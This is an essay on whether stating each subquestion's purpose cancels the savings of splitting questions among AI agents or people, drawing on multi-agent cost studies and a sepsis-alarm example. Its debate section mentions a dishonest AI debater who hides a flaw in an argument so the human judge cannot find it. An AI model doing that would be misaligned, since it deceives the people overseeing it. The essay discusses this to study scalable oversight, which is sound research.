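# Does Stating the Purpose of Each Subquestion Cancel the Savings of Decomposition?

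## What splitting a question saves and what the parts lose

When a question is too big for one person, somebody can split it into pieces for several people or AI systems to answer. Others check the answers, and somebody assembles the results. The original question, which somebody wants answered for some purpose, is the root question. Each piece is a subquestion, and the person or system that answers it, usually without seeing the whole problem, is a subanswerer. A checker judges whether the subanswer is acceptable. Subanswerers and checkers often need some idea of what the answer is for and how good it has to be. Somebody has to write this down and others have to read it, and if that takes enough effort, it could use up whatever the splitting gained.

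The extreme form of the practice is factored cognition, which means solving hard problems by combining small contributions from answerers who each have little context. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research organisation Ought, describes contributors who "don't know the big picture" and introduces them with a thought experiment. A person has a computer and 15 minutes, which is long enough to look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but too short to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. This person can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Each copy can in turn have 100 assistants of its own. Nobody works for longer than 15 minutes, yet two full levels of assistants come to 10,100 workers and about 2,500 hours of thought. Ought asks which problems such a tree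 of workers could solve and which, if any, it could not.

Researchers who work on the oversight of AI took up decomposition because people train AI systems partly by judging their output, which stops working once the output is too complicated to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed building the training signal for a hard task from solutions to easier subproblems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the current version of the reasoning, in which humans check the easier subtasks and their verdicts propagate up to the main task. A person with limited time or expertise, or a weak AI model that people trust more than a strong one, may be able to check small parts of a piece of work that neither could check whole. Ought also wanted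 short, explicit steps in narrow contexts because they leave a record of how people deliberate that a machine-learning system can learn from.

OpenAI tested the approach on novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised the summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Human labellers who had not read the book wrote sample summaries and compared the model's attempts one step at a time. The final summaries were sensible but often left out important details or missed the broader context, and they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production, so the evidence on what splitting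 saves comes from experiments and from engineers who build teams of AI agents for other purposes.

### What "savings" can mean

Splitting a question usually doesn't reduce the total work. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, reports that teams of AI agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as a single agent on an equivalent task. They use the extra tokens to copy context to several agents, exchange messages, and summarise results for the next agent. The work also grows when people do it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an experiment in which 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the root question. Splitting can still reduce the human share of the work. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting data without the recursive method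 would have taken over 50 times more human labour per data point. The method moved the reading from people to the model, so a labeller no longer had to read a whole novel to produce one judgment.

Splitting can also shorten the wait, but not reliably, even though several subanswerers can work at the same time. According to Anthropic, parallel agents finish sooner than the same agents would one after another, but they often take longer than a single agent because they do much more computation in total. The benefit of parallel work is mostly thoroughness, since several agents can search more material than a single agent can.

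Splitting a question can also improve accuracy. Language models tend to answer less well as irrelevant material builds up in their context, and a subanswerer with a short context of relevant material avoids some of that decline. Anthropic's example is a customer-support agent that has to diagnose a technical fault. Looking up the customer's order adds more than 2,000 tokens of purchase and shipping history to its context, nearly all of it useless for the diagnosis. If a second agent does the lookup, the first needs only the 50 to 100 relevant tokens.

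However, short contexts do not guarantee fewer errors. In *Hermes* (Li, Goswami and colleagues, 2026), a lead model handed tasks to helpers, each of which started with only the task text the lead model wrote. On competition mathematics, the larger models Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did at least as well with helpers as alone. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, fell from 37.1% correct alone to 16.2% with helpers. Context length cannot explain the fall, because Qwen3-4B could do a fair amount of the mathematics alone in a context just as short as any helper's. It lacked skill in deciding what to delegate and how to use the results, and further training in delegation closed the gap.

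The same experiment clearly shows the remaining benefit, a smaller load per answerer. The load is how much any one subanswerer or checker has to read and keep track of. No model had more than 8,000 tokens of context, but one lead model and up to six helpers could use 56,000 in total. The total work could therefore rise sevenfold without increasing the load on any one model.

Oversight schemes mainly need decomposition to reduce how much each checker has to read. They can use machine labour freely, but human judgment is scarce, and the checker cannot take in the whole task. Spending ten times as much on tokens may be worthwhile for someone who could not otherwise check the work at all. Splitting defeats its purpose if the brief (everything a subanswerer receives besides the material to work on) is so long that each checker has to read most of what the split was meant to spare them. Bowkis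 and colleagues point out that some subtasks will still call for judgment, and that splitting helps only if each subtask is easier for a human to judge correctly than the main task was. They treat it as an open question how often that holds for research on AI safety. Even a two-line subquestion can be as hard to judge as the root question if it leaves out the context that would have made it easy.

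### Purpose, criteria and background

When a question is split, the subquestions commonly omit its purpose, acceptance criterion and background facts. The purpose is what the asker will use the answer for. The acceptance criterion is the test a subanswer must pass before anyone uses it. The background facts are the parts of the wider situation that bear on the answer. A brief can include any of these without the others, and omitting each one does a different kind of damage.

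Competent people who aren't told the purpose of a subquestion can do careful work on the wrong thing. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had an AI model split questions into subtasks, about nine per question on average, and pass the ones it was unsure of to human raters. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that required a web search, but it did not rise on three sets of questions about deception. When the question was whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the model split up the surface content of the conversation. If the conversation was about gardening, the subtasks were about gardening advice, and none of them asked about deception. The test covered only 122 questions across eight datasets, so the sizes of the gains deserve little weight. The failure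 is still informative, because the model had access to the purpose when it split the questions but left it out of the subtasks.

A subanswerer without an acceptance criterion has to guess when to stop and what form the answer should take. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, offers a remedy that *DelegateEval* (2026) summarises as "contract-first decomposition". Under this approach, each subtask has an agreed way to verify its completion before work begins, and any subtask too subjective or complex to verify is split further until a test, a proof or some other reliable check is available. The framework's definition of delegation is broader than this remedy and includes "clarity of intent" and clear specifications of roles and boundaries, alongside the transfer of authority and responsibility.

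Both the subanswerer and the checker need the criterion. Without it, the checker can confirm that an answer is tidy and plausible but not that it meets the need. If only the checker has it, good work comes back for reasons the subanswerer could have addressed at the start. Anthropic's guide recommends giving a verifying agent the finished product, clear success criteria and the tools to test it, but not the history of how it was made. Criteria are usually shorter than histories, so this helps keep briefs short. According to the guide, a verifier given a loose criterion, such as making sure the thing works, runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success. "Run the full test suite and report all failures" is barely longer and makes that much less likely.

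Background takes up the most space of the three. Wu and colleagues found that a passage from late in a novel may make little sense to a summariser that has not seen what came before. The purpose and the standard were the same for every passage, so the problem was the missing plot. They gave the model summaries of earlier passages, as many as would fit. When they also included the earlier text itself, the model did worse because its limited context had no room to make use of it. Restoring background therefore used up some of the context that splitting the task was meant to save.

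### A hospital and its sepsis alarm

In an invented example, a hospital is deciding whether to adopt an automatic alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early warning matters because prompt fluids and antibiotics save lives. The hospital has 100,000 words of validation studies, supplier documents, staff rotas, incident reports and meeting minutes. At 250 words a minute, one person would need almost seven hours to read them. One of Ought's answerers, limited to 15 minutes, would get through fewer than 4,000 words and have no time left to think. So the hospital splits the root question, "Should we adopt this alarm?", and two of the subquestions are "What is the alarm's false-alarm rate?" and "Is that rate acceptable?"

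The first is nearly self-contained. Suppose the record includes results from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), which tested a real alarm, the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. Counted by patient, with each stay contributing only its highest relevant score, there were about six false alerts for every true one. Counted by prediction, with a check each hour of whether an alert was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours, there were 24. "False-alarm rate" could also mean the share of stays without sepsis that set off the alarm at some point, which was about 12%.

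A subanswerer given only the question could defend any of these figures, and a checker with a different one in mind would reject a correct answer. One added sentence prevents this. The subanswerer and checker can both apply the acceptance criterion "Give the number of false alerts per true alert, counted by patient, at the supplier's recommended threshold" without knowing why the hospital wants the number.

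No such sentence fixes the second subquestion. Six false alerts for every true one may be acceptable or too many, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which. In *From Sentiment to Signal*, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) calculate the alert burden of a different alarm in a 20-bed intensive care unit. If the system scores every patient six times a day and 5% of the scores trigger an alert, staff receive six alerts a day, and if one alert in five is useful, about five of the six are wasted. A unit that would tolerate only two a day, with at least one in three useful, would need an alarm that goes off much less often. They stress that these limits are illustrations. The right ones depend on staffing and workload, how urgent the condition is, whether the alert interrupts people, and what happens when a deterioration goes unnoticed. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review of the field,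 likewise ties the choice of alert threshold to a hospital's beds and staff as well as the model's accuracy.

The subanswerer also needs information about what the hospital would do without the warnings. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, warnings that came in time typically arrived two hours before the onset of sepsis. Tolerating the false alerts may bring a large benefit if nobody looks closely at patients between midnight and six, but very little if nurses on the ward already notice most cases that early.

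The answer to "Is that rate acceptable?" depends on the purpose, the criterion and the background, all of which a split tends to drop. The purpose here is to decide whether to adopt the alarm; a hospital that already owned it and only wanted to tune its threshold would need a different answer. An alarm with six false alerts per true one fails if the criterion is that at least one alert in three must be right, but passes if it is one in ten. The background includes how many nurses are on duty at night, how much harm a missed case does and how well the ward manages now. These facts are scattered through the rotas and incident reports, and some may be known only to the people who run the wards. Somebody has to gather them, write them into the brief and send it to the subanswerer and the checker, who both have to read it, and the hospital may have dozens of subquestions like this one. When does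 telling every subanswerer and checker what an answer is for, and what would count as good enough, use up what splitting the question saved?

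## The argument that briefing costs cancel the savings

One answer is that stating the purpose of each subquestion nearly always cancels the savings of decomposition. Programmers made this argument about human colleagues long before AI agents could delegate. *Lead-Developer Compression Ratios*, a blog post about managing software work, describes a good programmer who could do a task alone in 40 hours or hand parts of it to two to four competent colleagues. To delegate, the programmer would first have to break the task down and write a precise specification, because a wrong assumption about data structures would come to light too late to redistribute the work. Then the colleagues would need answers whenever the specification was ambiguous, a few of their pieces would be quicker to rewrite than to specify again, and testing the assembled parts would take at least an afternoon. The post predicts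 that anyone who timed this would save much less of the 40 hours than they had hoped.

Applied to subquestions, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A subanswerer needs to know the purpose and acceptance criterion of a subquestion in order to give a usable answer, and a checker needs them in order to judge it.
2. Conveying them costs work, because somebody has to write a brief and others have to read it.
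3. This cost recurs with every subquestion.
4. A brief with enough context in it is a large share of the whole problem.
5. Therefore the briefs use up what the split saved.

Premises 1 to 3 establish only that briefing takes some effort. Premise 4 is needed to show that the effort is large, because if a line or two were always enough, nobody would mind writing it for every subquestion. Later sections examine premise 1, which the sepsis alarm's false-alarm rate already puts in some doubt, and premise 4, on which the conclusion depends most. Premises 2 and 3 are about amounts, which simple arithmetic and records of AI agents at work can help estimate.

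### How fast the parts shrink

The figures here are an invented illustration, but the algebra holds for any split of this kind. Suppose that a problem consists of S words and that each split divides it evenly among b subanswerers. Without any context, each of them would read S/b words. Now suppose that each also receives a share a of the parent problem as context, so that a = 0.05 means 5% of the parent's words. Each part then has S/b + aS words, or S(1/b + a). If every part splits again in the same way, then after n rounds

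- each part has S(1/b + a)^n words,
- there are b^n parts, and
- the subanswerers at the bottom read S(1 + ab)^n words in total, which is the size of a part multiplied by the number of parts.

A 100,000-word problem, the size of the hospital's record, can be split into four parts, and each part into four again, until nobody has to read more than 2,000 words.

| Context share a | Size of a part relative to its parent | Rounds of splitting | Subanswerers at the bottom | Words each reads | Total reading relative to the original |
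|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 3 | 64 | 1,563 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 30% | 4 | 256 | 810 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 6 | 4,096 | 1,563 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 14 | about 268 million | 1,782 | about 4.8 million |
| 0.75 or more | 100% or more | never enough | | | |

Even a context share of 5% doubles the reading, because it makes each part a fifth larger, the excess compounds at every level, and the parts need a fourth round of splitting to get under the limit. At 25%, half of what each subanswerer receives is context, and 4,096 of them read 6.4 million words in total. At 50%, the parts still shrink, but getting them under the limit would take an absurd number of subanswerers. At 75%, a part contains a quarter of the parent's material plus context equal to three-quarters of the parent, so it is as large as the parent and further splitting doesn't help. In general, the parts stop shrinking once the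 context share a reaches 1 − 1/b, which is 50% for a two-way split and 90% for a ten-way split.

But context need not grow with the problem. Explaining why the hospital is asking about the alarm takes about as many words whether the reader has 25,000 words to read or 2,000. Suppose every brief is 500 words long, and each part consists of a quarter of everything its parent received plus a new brief. Each part then has 25,500 words after one round, 6,875 after two, 2,219 after three and 1,055 after four. After four rounds, 256 subanswerers read a total of 270,000 words, 2.7 times the original.

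Most of that increase comes from the last round. After three rounds, the total reading was only 1.4 times the original, and the parts were just over the limit. A 500-word brief is 2% of what a subanswerer reads after the first split but 47% after the fourth, so fixed briefs add proportionally more reading as the problem is split into smaller parts. They also keep every part from getting below 667 words, however often the problem is split. If the briefs were 1,500 words or longer, no part would get under 2,000.

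The four rounds take 340 briefs. If somebody writes each one separately, the briefing comes to 170,000 words for a 100,000-word problem. Many subanswerers may be able to use the same brief, which would cut the writing but not the reading. Both versions of the arithmetic leave out the reading needed to split the problem and the work of combining the answers, so the true totals would be higher.

### Two meanings of "cancel"

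Whether briefing cancels the savings depends on whether they are measured by total work or by work per answerer. In the model, giving human readers any context at all raises the total work above what the original problem would have taken. One reader would need almost seven hours to read the hospital's record, while the 256 subanswerers, each with a 500-word brief, would need 18 hours in total at the same speed. But the work per answerer still falls, from almost seven hours to about four minutes.

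The same split can therefore fail to reduce total work and still reduce the load on each checker. The blog post's programmer has to care about total work, because he wants to finish 40 hours of work in less time. Someone overseeing an AI system cares mainly about the load per checker. For the overseer, the argument succeeds outright only if context takes up so much of each part that the parts stop shrinking. In practice it could succeed well before that, since nobody can recruit 268 million checkers.

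For AI agents, splitting a task can reduce even the total amount of text processed. People usually read a page once, but an agent built on a language model processes its whole context again at each step, so in a long task it reads the early material many times. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, measured this on a bookkeeping task in which a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, kept a running balance through a list of transactions, some of which referred to earlier ones only by number. Either a single agent worked through the whole list in one conversation, or a fresh agent took over after every five transactions. Each fresh agent started from a note of about 300 tokens that gave the balance, the sums on hold and the most recent transactions. On lists of 100 transactions, the single agent processed 2.0 million tokens of input per list, while the series of agents processed 0.2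 million. The difference in price would be smaller, because providers discount text that a model has just processed.

The relay was also more accurate. It reached the exact final balance on 64% of lists of 20 transactions, against 49% for the single agent. At 50 transactions the figures were 18% and 4%, and at 100 they were 10% and zero. The relay's notes may have lost some information. Anchan and Sen estimate that the handoff loss, the extra failures from starting with a brief instead of the full context, was equivalent to a 3.5% chance of failure per handoff, although they had too few runs to rule out zero. The single agent lost more by carrying a growing history, as its error rate per transaction rose from under 3% with a short history to about 70% with a long one.

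From these measurements they calculated that handing over would become worthwhile on lists of about 10 transactions, though they did not test lists that short. In their model, if an agent were just as accurate with a long context as with a short one, every handoff would be a pure loss, however long the task.

### A rule that each delegation must be smaller

An engineer can also forbid delegation that makes no progress. An agent that can create helpers may pass its entire task to a helper with the same instructions, which may pass it on again, so that a chain of agents writes briefs and never does any work. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, guard against this in their system for managing the memory of AI agents. A subagent that wants to create another must state which part of its work it is handing over and which part it will still do itself. If it can't name anything it is keeping, the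 software rejects the request and tells it to do the work directly. Each subagent must therefore hand over less than it was given. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their tests, although they set no limit on depth.

The rule is the practical counterpart of the condition that 1/b + a must be less than 1, but it limits how much a helper has to do, not how much it has to read. A helper with a tenth of the task could still receive a brief nearly as long as the parent's whole context. The rule also lets an agent delegate all but a trivial part of its task, so it prevents endless chains of delegation better than it prevents wasteful ones.

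It also does not cover the four-way split in the arithmetic above. Ehrlich and Blackman exempt the lead agent, read-only agents that cannot create helpers, and any agent that divides its work among parallel siblings, because siblings do not form a chain. Their system lets a parallel split contain further parallel splits, but they report no endless recursion there either, and suggest this is because each level works on a strictly smaller unit. That is probably right for their example of repositories that divide into files, since a file needs little context from the other files, but a question that needed three-quarters of its parent as context would not get smaller.

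### What a brief costs an AI agent

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends that every brief give the exact question, the permitted sources, tools, and actions, the answer format, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty. A brief that covers all of this could be a paragraph or several pages long.

Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, measured the length of the text agents exchange, using records of 8,058 working sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Across 2,546 delegations, the mean brief was 2,640 characters, or roughly 440 words, and the mean report that came back was 5,054 characters. The mean result of a single tool call, such as opening a file or running a test, was 4,194 characters. On average, then, a brief adds less text than one more tool call, and the report adds nearly twice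 as much as the brief.

The median Claude Code session took in 22 tool results, or about 92,000 characters at the mean size. One brief is about 3% of that, which gives a rough estimate of the context share. If 3% were typical, premise 4 would be false for this kind of work. But the figure is based on the briefs that agents wrote, which may not be the briefs their helpers needed. A coding helper can also learn much of the background by opening the project's files, which someone answering an isolated question often can't do.

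In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) counts two kinds of overhead for each handoff in a task whose steps must happen in order: composing and parsing the message, and the reasoning the recipient needs to reconstruct what the message left out. In one example, an agent fixes a bug in three steps of 100 tokens each. If three agents do one step each, each of the two handoffs adds 25 tokens for communication and 20 for reconstruction, and the total rises from 300 to 390. The 30% increase is only illustrative, because the numbers are assumed. But the reconstruction overhead is easy to overlook, and a shorter brief may increase it.

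Premise 3 is true of present agents, which can delegate many times within one task. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), a study of three coding agents on long tasks, the mean number of subagents per task rose from about 16 to 68 as the tasks got harder. At the mean length that Rong He found, 68 briefs would contain about 180,000 characters, the equivalent of 43 tool results. The number of subagents varies greatly between products. On the hard tasks of one benchmark, Claude Code created an average of 134 subagents per task, while Codex generally used small groups.

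### Loss in the brief and loss in the report

A brief can also fail because the agent receiving it misunderstands it, and Rong He built a model that includes this. In the model, a task needs N findings, each of which is a fact, the contents of a file, or the result of a test. Agents at the bottom of a tree discover the findings, and each agent above them summarizes several reports into one and passes it up. The model calculates how many findings reach the root, the agent at the top that writes the final answer.

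A finding is less likely to survive a summary when the agent has more findings to summarize. For an agent that receives b findings, the model sets each one's chance of surviving at C × b^(−δ), where C is the chance when there is only one finding and δ is how quickly the chance falls as b grows. A single agent that handles all N findings therefore delivers C × N^(1−δ) of them on average. In a tree with k tiers of agents, each finding has to survive k summaries, so the tree delivers C^k × N^(1−δ).

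The second factor is the same in both cases. Smaller groups reduce the crowding in each summary, but a finding passes through more summaries, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each added tier still contributes an extra factor of C. A tree with k tiers also needs k − 1 briefs on the way down to each finding. If agents understand a brief with probability μ, the number of findings that arrive is C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−δ).

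Rong He estimated C at 0.571, μ at 0.939 and δ at 0.34 from records of agents at work. So only 57.1% of items survive a summary even without competition, and about one brief in sixteen goes off target. The formula predicts that, with 100 findings to collect, a single agent delivers about 12 and a lead agent with one tier of subagents delivers about 6.

Nearly all of that difference arises when agents report their findings back up the tree. If agents understood every brief perfectly, the second tier would still deliver only 57.1% as many findings as a single agent, and misunderstood briefs reduce this to 53.6%. The argument from briefing costs is about the briefs sent down the tree, so the near-halving isn't evidence for it. The two losses may be partly connected, though. A subagent that doesn't know what its answer is for has to guess which findings to report, so a poor brief may cause some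 of the omissions. The model treats the two losses as independent, so it can't show how often this happens.

The 57.1% figure also comes from single web search results, which are simpler than a subagent's report. Rong He took 550 cases in which a research agent's search returned one result, and checked whether the agent's next message mentioned it by its address or the distinctive words of its title. A result that the agent rightly ignored as useless counts as a loss, so the true loss of useful findings is probably smaller. The paper simply assumes that the same rate applies when one agent summarises another's report.

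The estimate for briefs rests on different evidence. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of the ways teams of AI agents fail. Its dataset, *MAD*, contains 1,642 records of complete runs from seven agent frameworks, each labelled yes or no for fourteen kinds of failure. One group of labels covers misalignment between agents, and Rong He took a yes on any label in this group as a sign that a brief had gone off target.

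The labels apply to whole runs, so the failure rate per brief has to be estimated from the number of handoffs. If each brief fails independently with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in h handoffs is 1 − (1 − q)^h. Fitting this formula to 1,012 usable runs, with a separate baseline for each framework, gave a q of 0.061. The recurrence in premise 3 turns this small risk per brief into a large risk per task. With 14 handoffs, the median for the framework ChatDev, the formula gives a 59% chance that at least one brief goes wrong, and 62% of ChatDev's runs carried such a label.

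The evidence for the estimate does not justify reporting it to three decimal places. The estimate depends on comparing runs of the same framework with different numbers of handoffs, and Magentic was the only framework where more handoffs were clearly associated with more failures. Runs that are already going wrong also tend to loop, which adds handoffs and inflates the apparent risk per brief. The model counts a misdirected subagent's entire contribution as lost, although such a subagent usually returns something usable. For these reasons, Rong He treats the penalty as an upper bound.

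The estimate also depends on which failure labels are counted. Cemri and colleagues report that the most common failure in the misalignment group is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which may have nothing to do with the brief. When Rong He counted only runs in which agents strayed from the task or ignored another agent's input, the share of briefs that went off target fell from one in 16 to about one in 43. The labels could also undercount failures, because a subagent that works carefully on the wrong question may leave an orderly record, and whoever labels the run could miss the mistake.

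### Where delegation starts to pay

One reason to add a tier, even if it loses nearly half the findings, is that it leaves the root with less to absorb and combine. With 400 findings, a lone agent has to take in all 400, while a lead agent above twenty subagents takes in twenty reports. Rong He stresses this because the root's context lasts for the whole task, so an error that gets into it stays there, whereas an error in a subagent's context may disappear when the subagent finishes.

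The other part is price. Rong He's measurements show that doubling the number of rounds in a session multiplies the input tokens by about 2.6, so cost rises faster than length. Subagents with short contexts avoid some of that growth, so a two-tier system can look for more findings on the same budget. The extra searching makes up for what the second tier loses only when the task is large enough. The break-even point is 246 findings if agents understand every brief, and 403 if one brief in sixteen goes off target. On smaller tasks, a single agent delivers more for the money. Both figures include the cost of the text in the briefs and reports.

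In the same equations, setting the length of the briefs to zero, while keeping the reports and the misunderstandings, lowers the break-even point only from 403 findings to about 395. Eliminating the misunderstandings lowers it to 246. In this model, then, the length of a brief matters much less than whether it is understood, and a longer brief would be well worthwhile if it prevented even a modest share of the failures. The calculation somewhat understates the cost of writing, because Rong He leaves out the price of generating text, which is higher than the price of reading it. The balance could be quite different for human subanswerers, whose reading time is the scarce resource.

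Most recorded sessions were far below either break-even point, with a median of 22 tool results for Claude Code and 40 for Codex. Of the sessions that used tools, 7.8% created a subagent. Under the model, delegation would produce a net saving in 0.7% to 11.3% of sessions, across the plausible parameter values. The observed rate falls within this range, but the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence. The agents also showed no sign of weighing this trade-off. They mostly delegated near the start of a session and became slightly less likely to delegate as their contexts filled up, which is when a subagent's shorter context would help most.

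The 7.8% figure also does not hold across all AI agents and tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review evidence scattered over many files, and their instructions neither required nor prohibited subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable in 44, while Claude Opus 5 and the Codex and Gemini agents never did. These large reading tasks suit delegation better than the typical session does.

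The break-even point will also move as models improve, but the direction is unclear. Anchan and Sen point out that a model that handles long contexts better gains less from splitting, so a single agent should remain the better choice for longer tasks. But better models may also lose less in handoffs, which would favor splitting. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of the same model half of the facts each and let them exchange messages until they agreed on an answer. The weakest of the eleven models tested lost about half of the success they had when working alone with all the facts. More capable models lost steadily less, though even the strongest lost some. The experiment tested two equals in conversation rather than a subanswerer with a brief, but the result suggests that a failure rate from MAST's 2025 runs may be too high for current agents.

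The clearest case of savings that survive the briefing is *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026), in which a leading model, GPT-6.1-Sol, kept the main coding work and handed searches and test runs to a small, cheap model. On 50 long programming tasks, the two models together solved 29, as many as GPT-6.1-Sol solved alone, while the leading model's cost fell from $2.11 to $0.70 per task. With the small model's work priced at market rates, the total would be $0.81. The briefs averaged 45 words. When Claude Opus 5.5 led instead, it wrote about 130 words per brief and its cost fell only to 69% of the original, mainly because it did less routine work to begin with.

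Delegation saved more on longer tasks, much as the break-even calculations would suggest. On tasks that would have taken the leading model alone more than 200 calls, delegation cut the typical cost to about a quarter and never raised it. On tasks that would have taken fewer than 25 calls, it cut the typical cost only to about 60%, and it raised the cost in 11% of them.

Splitting the work doesn't account for all of the savings, because the leading model already created subagents by default, at its own high price. The comparison is therefore between two ways of delegating. When Gu and Lin kept the expensive subagents and only added a short instruction about what to delegate and how briefly to report, the cost fell to 60%. Moving the subagents' work to the small model reduced it to 33%. Part of the instruction's savings came from less overhead, since the leading model had been making about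 23 calls per task to keep a task list and message its subagents.

The subquestions were also unusually easy to brief. In one example, the leading model had to add new module-loading options to a programming language. It asked a helper which files would need changing and which test commands were relevant, without saying what the change was. A helper can find the code that loads modules without knowing the purpose, and the leading model can check the answer by opening the file. A question like "Is that false-alarm rate acceptable?" would be much harder to delegate in 45 words.

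## Which subquestions need to know their purpose

Some subquestions are clear exceptions to the first premise, which was that subanswerers and checkers need to know a subquestion's purpose and acceptance criterion. A subquestion is purpose-free if its correct answer is the same whatever the asker's purpose. "What is 17 times 24?" is purpose-free, because the answer is 408 whether the asker is doing accounts or tiling a floor.

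The subquestion "Is that false-alarm rate acceptable?" needs its purpose stated, because a hospital deciding whether to adopt the sepsis alarm could need a different answer from one tuning an alarm it already owns.

The subquestion "What is the false-alarm rate?" needs a stated purpose because it doesn't specify which patients or period to cover, or whether to count by patient or by prediction. A manager who wants to know how many patients will get needless tests has reason to count by patient. One who wants to know how reliable the alarm is from hour to hour has reason to count by prediction, which gave a figure four times as high.

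Once the question specifies how to count, it has one correct answer for everybody, and the subanswerer doesn't need to know the purpose. Plain facts often need similar qualifiers. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France has a population of 64.5 million "as of 2026" and "excluding overseas departments". Without the date and the exclusion, a careful checker could reject a correct figure.

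So whether a subquestion is purpose-free depends on its wording as well as its subject. Someone who knows the purpose still has to choose the wording, but the subanswerer and checker then read only a dozen extra words instead of an account of the hospital's plans. Rewording would also work for the second subquestion if the hospital already knew its limit, because "Is the rate below five?" is purpose-free. Often the hospital doesn't know its limit, and most of the work is finding out what rate the wards can handle.

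The test also covers only whether an answer is correct, not how much work should go into it. A subanswerer who has found that the rate is "about six" can't tell from the question whether to stop there or work another day on the margin of error. So a subquestion can need an acceptance criterion even when it doesn't need to state its purpose. The first premise combines the criterion and the purpose into one requirement, but it is much more plausible for the criterion.

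### Checking one step of a computation

The clearest examples of subquestions that don't need to state their purpose come from long computations. Each step combines a few earlier results by a fixed rule, so anyone who has those results and the rule can check the step without knowing what the computation is for.

Researchers have built formal models of AI oversight on this fact. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) traces the proposal to a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation. The other either accepts the whole record or points to one step that does not follow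 from its inputs. The judge looks up that step's two inputs and its output, and checks whether they follow the step's rule.

Three values are enough because if the final result is wrong, there must be a first wrong step, and the inputs to that step are still right. An honest opponent can point to that step, and the judge can see the mistake from the three values. If every step follows from its inputs, the final result is right and a dishonest opponent has no wrong step to point to. For a computation of s steps, the judge reads log₂(s) bits to learn which step is in dispute, plus three bits for the values, for a total of 23 bits for about a million steps and 33 for about a billion.

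The judge in this model also has to know the rule for the disputed step, because that rule is the acceptance criterion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that everybody knows the structure of the computation in advance, so nobody has to tell the judge the rule, and they don't count it as reading.

Most questions that people want answered include steps that call for human judgment. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore let the computation consult a person at any step. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the judge needs only a fixed number of these human judgments, however long the computation is. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater also needs only a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent with no such limit. In their example, an AI system drafts a long legal contract, and a human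 rater reads a small number of sentences that does not grow with the contract's length.

The theorem limits how many judgments a person makes, but not how much the person must read to make each one. The model treats the length of a query separately, and the judge's working time grows in proportion to it. Suppose judging one indemnity clause requires the contract's definitions, its cap on liability and some knowledge of the client's worries. The query must include all of that, and in the worst case it is as long as the contract. The proofs therefore assume that briefs are short, so they can't be used as evidence for it.

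They also need an opponent who can find the bad step, because a check that takes seconds is of little use if nobody knows which step to check. *How to Avoid Debate* describes the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater builds an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

### A million steps with no statement of purpose

AI agents have carried out a purpose-free split on a very large scale. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone at the time could solve the puzzle with five or six disks,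 but their success rate collapsed with more.

MAKER gave each move to a fresh agent. The agent received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but not the rest of the history. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next agent.

At least three agents answered each step independently, and the system kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to one rival, then the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With one error in 1,000, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for short responses, a single agent per step would have almost no chance of completing a million steps without an error. A three-vote margin reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per step, so the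 whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent. To keep them close to independent, the system discarded responses that were too long or badly formatted, which tended to come from agents that were reasoning badly. The run used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, and finished without a mistake.

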